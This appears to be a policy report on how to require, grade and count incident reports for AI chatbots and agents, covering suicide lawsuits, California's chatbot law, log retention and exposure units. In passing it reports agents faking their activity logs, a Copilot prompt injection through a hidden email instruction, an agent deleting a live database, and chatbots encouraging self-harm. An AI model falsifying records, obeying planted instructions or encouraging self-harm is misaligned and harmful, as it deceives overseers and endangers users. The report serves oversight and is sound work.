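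These allegations would be evidence of contribution if the full records confirm them. The Shamblin exchange is strong on timing and content, while the Habib case depends on the cumulative effect of many conversations, which is harder to judge. But the plaintiffs' lawyers chose the passages, and a few lines from months of messages may leave out replies that urged the user to seek help.

Alternative causes are also difficult to exclude. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the Habib family, says police found no family or emotional cause for his death. An assessor using the drug safety categories might call such a case "possible" or "probable", depending on how much they trusted that finding. Either rating would be more than enough to require a report under a law modelled on drug safety.

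A company can report a death only if it learns of it, and a user who dies stops sending messages just as someone who loses interest in the product does. Habib's family had no information about what was on his devices for three months, and they filed their lawsuit almost six months after he died. Unless the law requires companies to look for deaths, for example by checking on users who showed signs of crisis and then stopped using the product, most reports would depend on relatives finding the conversations. Such checks would need strict privacy rules because they would identify people who had confided in a chatbot about their mental health.

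### What the companies answer, and where the cases stand

OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, not a product, and so falls outside the stricter standards of product liability law. Character Technologies, which makes the Character.AI companion chatbots, made a similar argument in an earlier case over a user's death, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. In its filing (reproduced in George Mason University, 2026), the company also argued that the US Constitution's protection of free speech barred the claims and that the plaintiff had identified no legal duty it owed.

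These defences concern whether a company is liable, not whether its chatbot contributed to a death, so a reporting law needn't wait for courts to settle them.

In November 2025, plaintiffs filed seven suits against OpenAI on behalf of six adults and a teenager, four of whom had died by suicide, according to Fortune (2025). A California judge ordered 12 cases to be coordinated in February 2026, and by December there were 33, now before Judge Ethan Schulman in San Francisco. Whether ChatGPT is a product remains a central question. A federal judge has also allowed a related wrongful-death suit to continue alongside a state case. He reasoned that the risks OpenAI knew about may differ between self-harm and harm to others, Daily Journal reports.

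State attorneys general are suing OpenAI too. They filed eight suits on 14 October, following one by Florida in June (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). They mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety, an accusation they may be able to prove without establishing what caused any particular death.

The number of lawsuits is a poor measure of the number of harms. Some lawsuits allege delusions or psychosis rather than a death, and some bereaved families will never see the conversations or find a lawyer. We therefore can't infer that the chatbot's effect is small just because 33 cases are far fewer than the 7,000 deaths that would occur by coincidence.

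### What California will count

California has chosen to count crisis referrals rather than deaths. California Legislature's *SB 243* (2025), which the governor approved in October 2025, regulates companion chatbots. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026) explains that operators must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, such as a hotline. From 1 July 2027, they must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many referrals they issued in the previous calendar year and their procedures for detecting and responding to suicidal thoughts.

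This rule has operators count how often a safeguard worked, so it is neither a presence rule nor a contribution rule. A conversation in which a chatbot encouraged suicide and never mentioned a hotline would add nothing to the total.

The number of referrals depends on four things, and a change in any of them can double it, as this invented example shows:

| | Users | Share expressing suicidal thoughts | Share of them detected | Referrals per detected user | Total referrals |
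|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 1 million | 2% | 50% | 2 | 20,000 |
| More users | 2 million | 2% | 50% | 2 | 40,000 |
| More distress | 1 million | 4% | 50% | 2 | 40,000 |
| Better detection | 1 million | 2% | 100% | 2 | 40,000 |
| More frequent notices | 1 million | 2% | 50% | 4 | 40,000 |

Only the third row describes users in greater distress, and the fourth describes an operator doing its job better. An operator that weakened its detection so that it found only a quarter of these users would report 10,000 referrals and look the safest.

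California's yearly report doesn't have to include the number of users. China's rules for AI companions require figures on users and time spent, but not on harms. If California also collected the number of users and the number of different people referred, its Office of Suicide Prevention could adjust for growth in use and for repeated notices to the same person. Finding out whether the counts changed because of distress or detection would take more work, such as having independent reviewers read a random sample of conversations to estimate how many cases the operator missed.

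Another version of the bill came closer to measuring whether chatbots contributed to self-harm. According to a California Legislature analysis, that version included two counts that the enacted law omits: how often operators detected suicidal thoughts, and how often a chatbot itself brought up suicide. It also required independent audits. The second count would have included cases where a chatbot sensibly asked a distressed user about suicidal thoughts, but auditors could have separated those from harmful suggestions.

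People also disagree about how many chatbots the law should cover. The legislature's analysts distinguished companions such as Replika from general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, but an industry association has since complained, in response to a later bill, that the legal definition is too broad. According to the California State Assembly, that bill would pause a conversation after a credible crisis message until a human moderator has reviewed it. Human reviewers would leave a record of false alarms, which would make the counts much easier to interpret, but they could be expensive. A chatbot with 50 million weekly users would need more than 300 full-time moderators, assuming OpenAI's published share and ten minutes per review.

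### How to measure an effect

Much of the early evidence comes from people who already believe a chatbot harmed them. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analyses 185 such accounts and explicitly doesn't try to estimate how common the harms are or whether chatbots caused them. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examines the conversations of people who experienced delusions and finds that the chatbot encouraged self-harm in a few cases. These studies are good evidence that dangerous replies occur, but without a comparison group they can't show whether chatbot users harm themselves more often than they otherwise would.

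Researchers could look for a comparison group by linking chatbot accounts to hospital and death records, much as the Nordic vaccine study linked vaccinations to diagnoses. But people who never use a chatbot are becoming rare and may differ from users in many ways. Comparing users of two similar chatbots would remove some of these differences, as comparing two diabetes drugs did in the Scandinavian study of suicide. This comparison would show whether one chatbot was riskier than the other, but it would miss any harm common to both.

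Researchers could also compare each person with themselves, by checking whether people used a chatbot more in the week before a suicide attempt than in earlier weeks. This removes the influence of lasting traits, such as a long history of depression. But a worsening crisis could still lead someone both to talk to a chatbot more and to attempt suicide.

The most convincing design would be a randomised comparison of two versions of a chatbot. A company introducing a new safeguard could give it to a random half of users first, then compare the two groups' hospital visits for self-harm. Giving some people a version the company believes is more dangerous would be unethical, but in a gradual release some users have to wait anyway. Deaths from self-harm are so rare that an 80% chance of detecting a 10% reduction from 14 per 100,000 a year, at the usual 5% significance level, would require following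 about 21 million people for a year. Only the largest chatbot companies have that many users, and they would need access to death records. Self-harm that leads to hospital treatment is more common, so a smaller trial could measure it.

All these designs estimate a net effect, which can hide serious failures. If a chatbot saved 300 people a year by persuading them to seek help, and contributed to the deaths of 200 others, a perfect study would show a net 100 lives saved per year. Engineers would still need reports of the 200 deaths, including the conversations, to find out what went wrong.

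## Deciding when an AI agent was involved: the rules compared and a test built from them

A reporting law for AI agents has to bring in the cases that engineers need to study without requiring a report of every harm that happens while an agent is running. The existing rules strike this balance in different ways:

| Rule | Type | Window | Standard of proof | Who must know | Mainly misses | Over-reports |
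|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US crash Order | Presence, or contribution if there was no contact | 30 seconds | None, or an allegation | Carmaker or fleet operator | Crashes the company never hears of | Crashes other drivers caused |
| US drug trials | Contribution | None | "Reasonable possibility" | Trial sponsor | Harms that resemble ordinary illness | Known side effects, expected illnesses |
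| Approved drugs, unprompted reports | Contribution, presumed | None | Somebody's suspicion | Manufacturer | Reactions nobody links to the drug | Coincidences, especially after publicity |
| US medical devices | Contribution | None | "May have been a factor" | Manufacturer or hospital | Wrong outputs nobody notices | Faults unrelated to the AI |
| EU device trends | Rise in a rate | Manufacturer's choice | Statistical significance | Manufacturer | Products that were always bad | Chance clusters |
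| US state AI laws | Contribution, usually with actual harm | None | Discovery or reasonable belief | Frontier developer | Break-ins that injure nobody | Probably very little |
| EU AI Act | Contribution | None | "Reasonable likelihood", or suspicion for a death | Provider | Cumulative harm | Doubtful cases that companies file to be safe |
| California chatbot law | Count of crisis referrals | Calendar year | None | Operator | Harm without a referral | Repeated referrals of one person |

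Presence rules are easy to apply, but they work best when the system runs briefly, the harm is rare and easy to recognise, and the log covers the right period. With a one-hour window, an accounting agent that runs for ten minutes each night would be present for about 5% of the faults that occur at random times in a company, while an agent that answers email around the clock would be present for all of them.

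Contribution rules can cover harm that appears months later, but the company usually decides whether its own product contributed. Medtronic accepted only one of 16 alleged misses by its heart monitors, while drug trial sponsors send regulators far more reports than the rules require. Such counts depend partly on what the company fears. The rules that best limit this discretion rely on someone else's suspicion. A drug company can't withhold a patient's unprompted report just because it doubts that the drug caused the harm, and another driver's allegation is enough for a robotaxi to count as involved even if it touched nothing.

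Exemptions also need careful wording. Wei and Heim describe a study of US state data breach laws, some of which exempted encrypted data. Companies didn't report breaches even when the thieves had taken the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.

### Why a time window fails for agents

An agent might write flawed payment code in March that a criminal exploits in November. If the company stopped using the agent in June, a one-week presence window would miss the breach. If the agent still writes code every day, the window would include the breach, but only because of the agent's unrelated work that week.

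Lengthening the window doesn't solve this. Suppose many companies each use a coding agent for one short project, and the flaws it leaves take eight months on average to cause harm, with a constant risk over time. A seven-day window would catch about 3% of the harms and a one-year window about 78%. But under the one-year rule, every company that had used the agent in the past year would have to report every breach, whatever caused it. Messages create the same problem, since wrong advice about a tax deadline may not cost the customer anything until a penalty arrives a year later.

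It makes more sense to start from the thing that failed. After the November breach, the company can look up who wrote the faulty code, however long ago that was.

### A staged test

The following test is an inference from the cases, not existing law:

1. A company files a short report once it knows of facts, or a specific allegation, suggesting that an agent's action was part of the chain of events behind a listed harm or near miss.
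2. The severity of the harm sets the deadline.
3. Investigators grade the cause later, on a published scale.
4. Companies report harms that merely happened while an agent was active only as periodic totals.

An action is part of the chain if the agent created, changed, approved or sent something through which the harm occurred, or failed to do something it was supposed to do. The listed harms could be death or serious injury, unauthorized access to someone else's system, serious disruption of a service, and loss of data or money above a set amount. A near miss would count only if the action reached a live system and would probably have caused one of these harms if nothing had stopped it, so cheating that stays inside a test environment would not count.

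An allegation has to describe something the agent did, such as "their agent sent my records to a stranger." "They use AI" isn't enough. The company can say in the report that it doubts the claim, but it can't withhold the report for that reason.

If companies have to report only when they suspect an agent was involved, they have an incentive not to check. After any listed harm, the deployer should therefore have to search its logs for agent actions on the affected files, accounts or patients. Finding one would be a reason to investigate further, but wouldn't by itself require a report, because the agent may have opened a patient's record for an unrelated reason.

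The short report should come before the investigation ends. OpenAI has apologised for its handling of the breach of Australia's Medicare statistics portal and, according to Fischer and Presta, admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings before finishing its internal investigation. When a detailed account would get in the way of fixing the problem, Arnold and Llerena suggest a simple notice followed by a fuller report. The notice should give separate dates for the action, its detection and the warning to those affected. These dates were months apart in the false police tip case that Hoefer discusses.

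The deadlines could borrow from existing laws:

| Worst known or alleged outcome | Short report due |
|---|---|
| Continuing danger to life, or an agent still out of control | 24 hours |
| Death, serious injury or entry to someone else's system | 72 hours |
| Other listed harms | 15 days |
| Near misses | In a quarterly batch |

Each period would start when the company has the facts or the allegation, not when it has confirmed them. If a harm turns out to be worse than it first appeared, the shorter deadline would start when the company discovers this.

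### Grading the cause

The drug safety categories adapt fairly easily to agents:

| Grade | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Established | Records show that the harm needed the agent's action, or that the action was enough to cause it |
| Probable | The records fit and other explanations are unlikely |
| Possible | The action could have contributed, but something else could have caused the harm alone |
| Unlikely | The records point to another cause |
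| Unassessable | Essential records are missing |

The EU's but-for test misses cases where either of two failures would have caused the harm alone, because preventing just one of them would not have prevented the harm. The words "or that the action was enough to cause it" cover these cases.

The provider and the deployer would each propose a grade, and an independent investigator would decide the most serious cases. A report would be kept even if its grade was low. Regulators should publish how many of each company's cases are unassessable, so that a company can't improve its record by keeping poor logs.

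Some proposals put the judgment about cause much earlier. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) tries an eight-step procedure on ten incidents. The first step screens out events that AI didn't help cause, though it allows for different levels of confidence. The procedure discarded an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, in which nobody had confirmed that AI played a part. This is reasonable for the procedure's purpose of deciding what needs international attention. It would be a poor way to decide what companies must report, because a report may be what leads someone to check whether AI was involved.

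Grading shows how strongly the evidence links the agent to the harm, but engineers also need to know what went wrong. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* sorts the causes into three groups:

- System factors come from how developers built the agent, including its training data, its standing instructions and the software connecting the model to its tools.
- Contextual factors come from the particular job, such as a vague request, excessive access or a web page with malicious instructions.
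- Cognitive errors are visible failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly. The term describes behaviour and doesn't imply a human-like mind.

One incident can involve a software flaw, an attacker and the model's own behaviour. In 2025 researchers found that a malicious email could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant reveal private data. An attacker put an email with hidden instructions in the user's inbox, the software didn't filter them out, and the model followed them. Public notices explained what happened, but not whether the model had mistaken the instructions for the user's or recognised that they weren't and followed them anyway. The two cases might need different fixes.

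*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that store and reuse information, describes a study in which corrupted shared memory looked like a misaligned model. An operator who diagnosed such a problem too hastily could spend weeks retraining the model instead of isolating the corrupted memory.

### Counting mere presence

The last part of the test covers harms that nobody has linked to an agent's actions. A hospital might report that its wards ran out of a medicine on 40 days in a quarter, and that its ordering agent was active on 38 of them. If the agent is active almost every day, this overlap is very weak evidence that it contributed to the shortages. But if shortages doubled at hospitals that adopted the agent and stayed level elsewhere, the regulator would have a signal that no single report contained.

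These totals require no patient details or judgment about cause. Analysts would then estimate how many of the harms were coincidences, as in the Nordic vaccine study.

### Who holds the evidence

The evidence is usually split among at least three organisations. The model provider runs the model, the deployer gives the agent its task, and a tool operator runs a service the agent uses, such as a database or payment system.

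| Evidence | What it can settle | Usual holder |
|---|---|---|
| Agent identifier | Which agent acted, and for whom | Deployer, with a matching account at the model provider |
| Model version and settings | Whether investigators can repeat the task | Model provider |
| The model's inputs and outputs | What led to the action | Model provider and deployer |
| Action log | What the agent changed, and when | Deployer and tool operator |
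| Permissions | What the agent could do | Deployer or user |
| Human approvals | What a person saw before agreeing | Deployer |

A victim may have only a record of what the agent did on the victim's systems. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) proposes planting distinctive text, such as an invented reference number, where the agent will read it. The model provider then searches its logs from a narrow period for that text and finds the account responsible. This worked almost perfectly in tests where the agent's operator wasn't trying to hide. But the agent has to read the planted text, so the method helps most while an incident is still going on.

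Tracing an agent involved in an older incident requires an identifier that stays the same over time. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) recommends giving each agent a unique, persistent identifier with cryptographic protection. If tool operators recorded it with every action, a victim could ask the provider or a regulator to trace the agent without learning the customer's name.

A log also has to contain the right details. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a log that shows a database call but not the query or the data returned. Investigators couldn't tell from it whether the agent had read one record or a million. Records of approvals also need to include any earlier attempts. If a safety check blocked an agent's first email and a person approved a reworded version, a log of only the second attempt would look normal.

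Companies can make logs tamper-evident by including in each entry a digital fingerprint of the previous one, so an entry that is changed later no longer matches its fingerprint. This doesn't help if the entry was false from the start. OpenAI's agents faked parts of their activity logs during the Hugging Face breach, so software outside the agent's control should write the log. An agent's own account of what it did is also weak evidence. Matias and Zhang warn that reinforcement learning can reward models for misleading testers and investigators.

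How long companies keep logs may matter most for delayed harm. According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, in 2025 Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its usage rules. Anthropic and OpenAI also let approved customers opt out of data storage. If harm takes eight months on average to appear, as in the coding example, only about 12% of cases would surface within 30 days.

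Companies could keep full conversations briefly and a much shorter record for longer. The shorter record would include the agent identifier, model version, permissions, actions and approvals. For code, companies should keep this record as long as the code is in use, which is easy if they label each change with the agent that wrote it. After a report or credible allegation, everyone holding the fuller logs would have to stop deleting them.

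### Duties along the supply chain

The deployer should normally file the report, because it is closest to the harm. Wei and Heim cite a European poll in which 81% of consumers who had a problem with a product told the retailer or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and 10% told a government agency. Deployers therefore need a way to receive complaints and a duty to pass them on.

If a model provider or tool operator learns of an incident first, it should file the report instead. One report would be enough if the others confirmed it and added what they knew. The provider should also search for the same failure among its other customers, which no single deployer can do. A single contact point could send each report to the right agency, as the US National Response Center does for oil spills and railway accidents.

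Governments are still working out this division of labour. NIST, the US standards agency, held a workshop on managing AI incidents in May, and its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users as an area for future work.

### One incident or many

A regulator can avoid the counting problem that Sidhu and colleagues raise by recording the number of faults, harmful events and affected parties separately:

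| | Faults | Harmful events | Customers affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A: one bad update deletes files in 40 runs | 1 | 40 | 1,000 |
| Agent B: 40 unrelated mistakes | 40 | 40 | 40 |

A harmful event would be one run of an agent that causes harm, however many files or people it affects. Agents A and B each had 40 such events, but B had far more faults and A affected far more customers. An engineer would fix A's single fault first. Events are the natural count for a rate, but A's 40 events share a cause, so the usual formula for independent events would make its rate look more certain than it is.

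Under this rule, Anthropic's 20 stray visa applications would count as one suspected fault and up to 20 events, depending on how many runs produced them.

Reports with a shared cause should carry a common label, which the regulator can change as the investigation proceeds. Severity thresholds should apply to the combined total as well as to each event. Gomez and colleagues point out that EU finance rules already require firms to combine computer incidents with the same root cause. They also describe users of xAI's Grok making about 6,700 sexualised images an hour of people who hadn't consented. Reporting each image separately would produce more than 160,000 reports a day, so one report with a running total would be much more useful.

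If agents from two companies contribute to a harm, that harm should count once in the overall total and once in each agent's figures. The agents' figures would then add up to more than the total, so regulators would need to publish both.

### A deleted database

Wei and Heim mention a real case in which an AI system accidentally deleted all of a company's code. In a hypothetical version, a retailer asks an agent to clear out test data, and the agent deletes the live customer database. Backups restore everything except six hours of orders.

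The retailer learns of the incident the same morning and has 15 days to file, assuming the loss is above the threshold. The agent's log shows the command and the database host's records confirm it, so the grade is "established". The inadequate backup made the harm worse, but it doesn't change the agent's role. The analysis would probably list excessive access as a contextual factor and the confusion of live data with test data as a cognitive error. If the backup had restored every order, this would be a near miss, reported in the quarterly batch.

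A presence rule would handle this case equally well, because the harm followed the action within seconds.

### A flaw that waits eight months

In the payment code example, an engineer approved the agent's work in March, and the thief took 40,000 customer records in November. The reporting deadline runs from November, when somebody suspects that the agent wrote the faulty lines. The agent remains part of the causal chain despite the engineer's approval and the thief's crime.

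The grade depends on whether the thief had another way in. If the flaw was the only way in, the grade is "established". If the thief also had a stolen password that opened the same records, the grade is "possible", unless the logs show which route the thief took. Whether a human programmer would have made the same mistake is a separate question. One breach can't settle it, but comparing breaches per thousand changes made by agents and by people might.

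*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), the voluntary federal guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA released in October, would probably exclude this case. It covers only actions an agent was not instructed to take, and here the agent did what the company asked, but badly.

Counting every ordinary bug as a near miss would overwhelm the reporting system. Companies should therefore report an unexploited flaw only if it reached a live system and exposed something serious. Gomez and colleagues describe researchers who got into an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, in under three minutes. They found about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens, which work like passwords. The staged test would cover that flaw only if an agent had helped create it. Otherwise, ordinary cybersecurity rules would apply.

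### Harm between two companies' agents

A supermarket's purchasing agent resends an order if it gets no confirmation within 60 seconds. The supplier's sales agent takes 90 seconds to confirm and treats every message as a new order. Over a weekend, 600 orders for fresh food become 1,200 deliveries, and much of the food spoils.

Neither agent broke its instructions, and each would have worked with a different partner. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* that failures between different organisations' agents can be beyond the controls of any one organisation. Under the staged test, the supermarket and the supplier would file one joint report naming both agents as interacting causes. Both agents would be graded "established", because the surplus would not have occurred without the behaviour of both. The regulator would count one fault and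 one entry for each agent, and could search for other pairs with the same timing problem.

This is harder when one of the agents belongs to a stranger. In another incident that Gomez and colleagues examined, a coding agent publicly attacked a volunteer who had rejected its contribution to a software project. Nobody identified the agent's operator or its model. The volunteer should still be able to file a report, with those fields marked "unknown", in case a later report fills them in.

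### Privacy, cost and open-weight models

Detailed logs can contain medical questions, trade secrets and private messages. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* recommends putting only redacted or non-sensitive parts in reports and giving investigators fuller records on request. Even the thin record could reveal that somebody used a mental health agent at 3 a.m. every night. Regulators would need to strictly limit who can search it, and some users would reasonably object to its existence.

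Logging itself adds little delay. Nian and colleagues measured a median of 8.3 milliseconds for checking each action and writing a tamper-evident record, or about eight seconds for an agent that takes 1,000 actions. The staff time needed for reporting could be a much larger burden. Wei and Heim cite a healthcare estimate of up to 300 near misses for every harmful event. At that ratio, 100 harmful events would come with 30,000 near misses. Reporting those near misses at two hours each, NHTSA's allowance for a crash report, would take about 30 people a year. Reporting them in quarterly batches would avoid most of that work.

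Open-weight models are a more serious problem because their developers can't see most of what people do with them. The staged test partly avoids this by giving the main duty to deployers and by applying to agents of any size. If a hosting company runs the model, it can also search its logs, as Chocron and colleagues propose. When people run a model on their own computers, only the deployer, the tool operator and the victim can report, and a criminal deployer won't. Incident counts for open-weight models will therefore be too low, so a regulator shouldn't take a low count as evidence that these models are safer.

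### Self-incrimination

A company that reports quickly may be creating evidence against itself. Aviation deals with this by having NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines, run a voluntary reporting system. NASA removes names, and the aviation regulator generally can't use the reports to punish people. Wei and Heim report that the system has received more than two million reports since 1975. But when the US railway regulator copied it, only 23 of about 800 railway companies took part.

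AI companies could easily behave more like the railways, since they compete fiercely and share little technical information. Gomez and colleagues note that developers are often the only ones who can see a danger before it causes harm, and have the least incentive to report it, so a purely voluntary system is unlikely to be enough.

A reasonable compromise would make the short report compulsory but prevent regulators and plaintiffs from using it as an admission. Companies could also be exempt from fines for near misses they report on time. The protection shouldn't cover the underlying logs, which investigators and courts could still demand, or companies that delayed reporting in the hope of avoiding detection.

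## What to divide by: exposure measures for AI agents

Regulators can turn incident reports into rates by dividing by miles for cars and patient-years for medicines. AI agents have no agreed unit of use, and the choice of unit can change which of two products looks safer.

The table shows made-up figures for two agents over one year. Agent X, whose tasks take two minutes each, had 40 incidents. Agent Y, whose tasks take an hour each, had 10. An outside action is one that changes something beyond the agent's own workspace, such as sending an email, paying a bill or deleting a customer's file.

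| Unit | Agent X | Agent Y | X, incidents per million | Y, incidents per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 1 million | 50,000 | 40 | 200 |
| Tasks | 200 million | 5 million | 0.2 | 2 |
| Agent-hours | 6.7 million | 5 million | 6 | 2 |
| Outside actions | 10 million | 20 million | 4 | 0.5 |

X looks five times safer per user and ten times safer per task, but Y looks three times safer per hour and eight times safer per outside action. If incidents are independent, all four differences are statistically significant. Each company could use accurate figures to advertise its agent as the safer one.

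### Six possible units

| Unit | What it measures | Who can count it | What inflates it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | People or organisations exposed | Owner of the product | Dormant or duplicate accounts |
| Sessions | Stretches of continuous use | Owner of the product | A shorter time-out, which splits one session into several |
| Tokens | Text the model reads and writes | Model provider | Long-winded reasoning, repeated inputs |
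| Tasks | Jobs that somebody gives the agent | Deployer | Logging each step as a task |
| Agent-hours | Time that agents spend running | Deployer or hosting company | Slow models, idle agents |
| Outside actions | Changes beyond the agent's workspace | Deployer and tool operator | Retries, one change made in many small steps |

Counting more tasks lowers the incident rate, so a company that wants a good safety record has a reason to inflate its count. If Y's maker logged every two minutes of work as a separate task, Y would have 150 million tasks and 0.07 incidents per million, a third of X's rate.

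Tokens, the fragments of words that models process, are the easiest unit to check because customers pay for them. But the number of tokens has little to do with most harms, since an agent that writes ten pages of reasoning before it pays a bill has still made only one payment.

Model providers often can't count sessions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) explains that the company has no reliable way to link separate requests from a business customer's software into one session. It can link them for Claude Code, its own coding agent, because it controls the whole product. If a law required model providers to report session totals, they could give good figures for their own products but would have to guess for products their customers built.

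The number of incidents per agent-hour depends on how fast the agent works. Anthropic offers a mode of one model that produces output 2.5 times faster than usual. If an agent spent all its time producing output, switching to that mode would multiply its incidents per hour by 2.5, even if it did the same work equally well. Companies would also need a rule for counting hours when an agent hands parts of a job to helper agents. Ten helpers working at the same time for six minutes could count as six minutes or as an hour.

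Outside actions are closest to the harms that the staged test covers, but the damage they can do varies widely. Anthropic had its model Claude classify 998,481 tool calls, which are requests by an agent to use a tool. Only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as emailing a customer. If all the harm came from those, the rate per irreversible action would be 125 times the rate per tool call. Anthropic also couldn't tell whether some actions, including financial trades, were real or simulated, although the operator of the trading system could.

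### Matching the unit to the harm

The divisor should be the number of opportunities for the harm in question. If X's and Y's incidents are all mistaken payments and wrongly edited records, outside actions are the natural unit, because an agent that only reads and answers can't cause either. X takes an outside action in at most one task out of 20, while Y averages four per task. X's low rate per task therefore shows mainly that people seldom ask it to do anything that could cause such incidents.

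Other harms need other units. Wrong advice about medicines could be counted per request for such advice. If thieves steal personal details that an agent has stored, the number of users is more relevant than the number of tasks. An agent that browses the web may come across malicious instructions on any page, so the number of pages read would suit attacks of that kind.

The right unit also depends on who is asking. A customer choosing between X and Y may want to know the chance of an incident in a year of normal use, which is 40 per million for X and 200 per million for Y. An engineer comparing how reliably the two agents handle payments needs the rate per payment. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues for this reason that exposure is part of what an evaluation measures rather than a correction to add later.

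*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) offers a template that requires analysts to name who or what is at risk, what exposes them to the harm, which event to count and over what period. For agents, an analyst might ask how many of the payments that agents make without human approval on behalf of shops go to the wrong account each quarter.

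For delayed harm, the exposure has to come from the period when the agent acted, which is March in the payment code example, not November. If use of coding agents doubled every eight months, dividing November's breaches by November's use would halve the apparent rate.

### Splitting by permissions, setting and version

Even a well-chosen unit can mislead if it combines safe and dangerous work. Suppose all of X's and Y's outside actions are either edits to records or payments:

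| | X, actions | X, incidents | X, per million | Y, actions | Y, incidents | Y, per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edits | 4 million | 1 | 0.25 | 19.2 million | 5 | 0.26 |
| Payments | 6 million | 39 | 6.5 | 0.8 million | 5 | 6.25 |
| All | 10 million | 40 | 4 | 20 million | 10 | 0.5 |

Y's eightfold advantage disappears when the two agents are compared on the same kind of work. They are about equally reliable at each kind, but X's customers use it mainly for payments. If a regulator relied on the combined rate and persuaded those customers to switch to Y, the customers would have about as many payment errors as before.

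Splitting the figures by permission is practical because the deployer sets permissions in advance and the software can record them. Anthropic's *Zero risk isn't the job*, a guide for companies' security chiefs, distinguishes read-only access from permission to change things. It also covers on whose behalf an agent acts and what untrusted content it reads. A regulator could start with three levels: read-only access, reversible changes, and irreversible changes. It could then separate actions that a person approved from those taken without human approval.

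The setting also matters, because an error in a hospital's orders can do more harm than the same error in a hobbyist's shopping list. Tests need their own category. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests some models with open internet access and safety filters switched off, so incidents in those tests shouldn't count towards the rate for public use.

Figures for each model version can reveal a bad update. Suppose Y's maker released a new version near the end of the year. The old version took 18 million outside actions and had four incidents, while the new one took 2 million and had six. The average is still 0.5 incidents per million actions, but the new version's rate is 3 per million, more than 13 times the old one's. If the versions were equally safe, the new one would have six or more of the ten incidents by chance about once in 7,000 times.

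Splitting the data makes each rate less certain. Y's five payment incidents are compatible with a true rate of about 2 to 15 per million. Regulators should still collect the figures in detail, because they can combine small categories later but can't split a total.

### What data exist now

The broadest public data on agents come from AISI. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) covers 177,436 tools that developers published between November 2024 and February 2026, all using the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to other software. An MCP server is a small program that offers an agent one or more tools, such as a calendar, a web browser or a cryptocurrency wallet.

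Stein sorted the tools into those that read data, those that analyse it and those that act on the outside world. Action tools' share of downloads rose from 27% to 65% over the 16 months. The number of servers that could make payments grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. Before any incident occurs, a financial regulator can learn from such trends that agents are starting to move money. The project is a collaboration with the Bank of England, according to AISI's summary of the study, *How are AI Agents used?*

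Download counts can't serve as a denominator, though, because they measure installations rather than use. A company that sets up a fresh virtual machine every morning may download the same tool 250 times a year, while another installs it once and uses it a million times. Stein could match only 3,854 of 19,388 servers to download figures, and had to assume that each installation meant one use of every tool on the server. The data also miss private tools and most connections that people add inside a chatbot.

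Monthly downloads rose 175-fold, from about 80,000 in January 2025 to 14 million in February 2026. If reported agent incidents had risen tenfold over the same period, incidents per download would have fallen by 94%. That could mean agents became much safer, or merely that more developers tried out tools.

Even within this one dataset, the share of action tools depends on the unit. They make up 36% of published tools but 65% of downloads. In Stein's comparison of several studies of AI use, computing and mathematical work makes up 58% of tokens on one platform, 30% of queries to a browser agent and 92% of downloads of agent tools. The products differ as well as the units, so these figures don't show how much of all agent use is computing work.

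Developers have better data but publish little of it. In the sample from early 2026, Anthropic estimated that 80% of tool calls came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as limited permissions or human approval. Nearly half the calls were for software engineering. These are shares of a sample, so an analyst would still need the total number of calls to calculate a rate. Sampling individual calls also gives extra weight to jobs with many steps. The figures are also going out of date quickly, since Claude Code's user base doubled in about the six weeks before they were published.

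User totals are easier to find. Meta released Muse, a system for agents, in September, and Matias and Zhang note that it quickly passed four million users. That figure doesn't show how often those users let an agent act for them.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires search engines to publish their average monthly users in the EU at least every six months, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. ChatGPT's search feature had 11.2 million monthly EU users in October 2024 and 41.3 million in March 2025, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU*. Search Engine Journal gives 159.1 million for the six months to March 2026, and OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* page gives 185.6 million for the six months to September.

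*What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) notes that the count covers only people who use search, "only a slice" of ChatGPT's users. It also notes that OpenAI has since built search fully into the product, so some of the growth may come from existing users whose questions now trigger a search. Someone who searches once a month counts as much as someone who searches all day.

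Even so, the Act shows that a law can require regular usage figures from companies with no incidents to report. Under the Act, search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU can face stricter duties, so a company near that threshold has a reason to count too few users, while one that wants a low incident rate has a reason to count too many. If regulators used the same figure for both purposes, undercounting would raise a company's incident rate, and overcounting could subject it to the stricter duties.

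### Estimates without official figures

Researchers have tried to fill the gap with indirect measures. Mengesha and colleagues estimated how often US users sought support from chatbots about suicide or self-harm, and how often the chatbot encouraged these or failed to discourage them:

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations seeking support | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times |
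| Conversations with a harmful reply | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times |
| Share with a harmful reply | 60% | 33% | 0.55 times |

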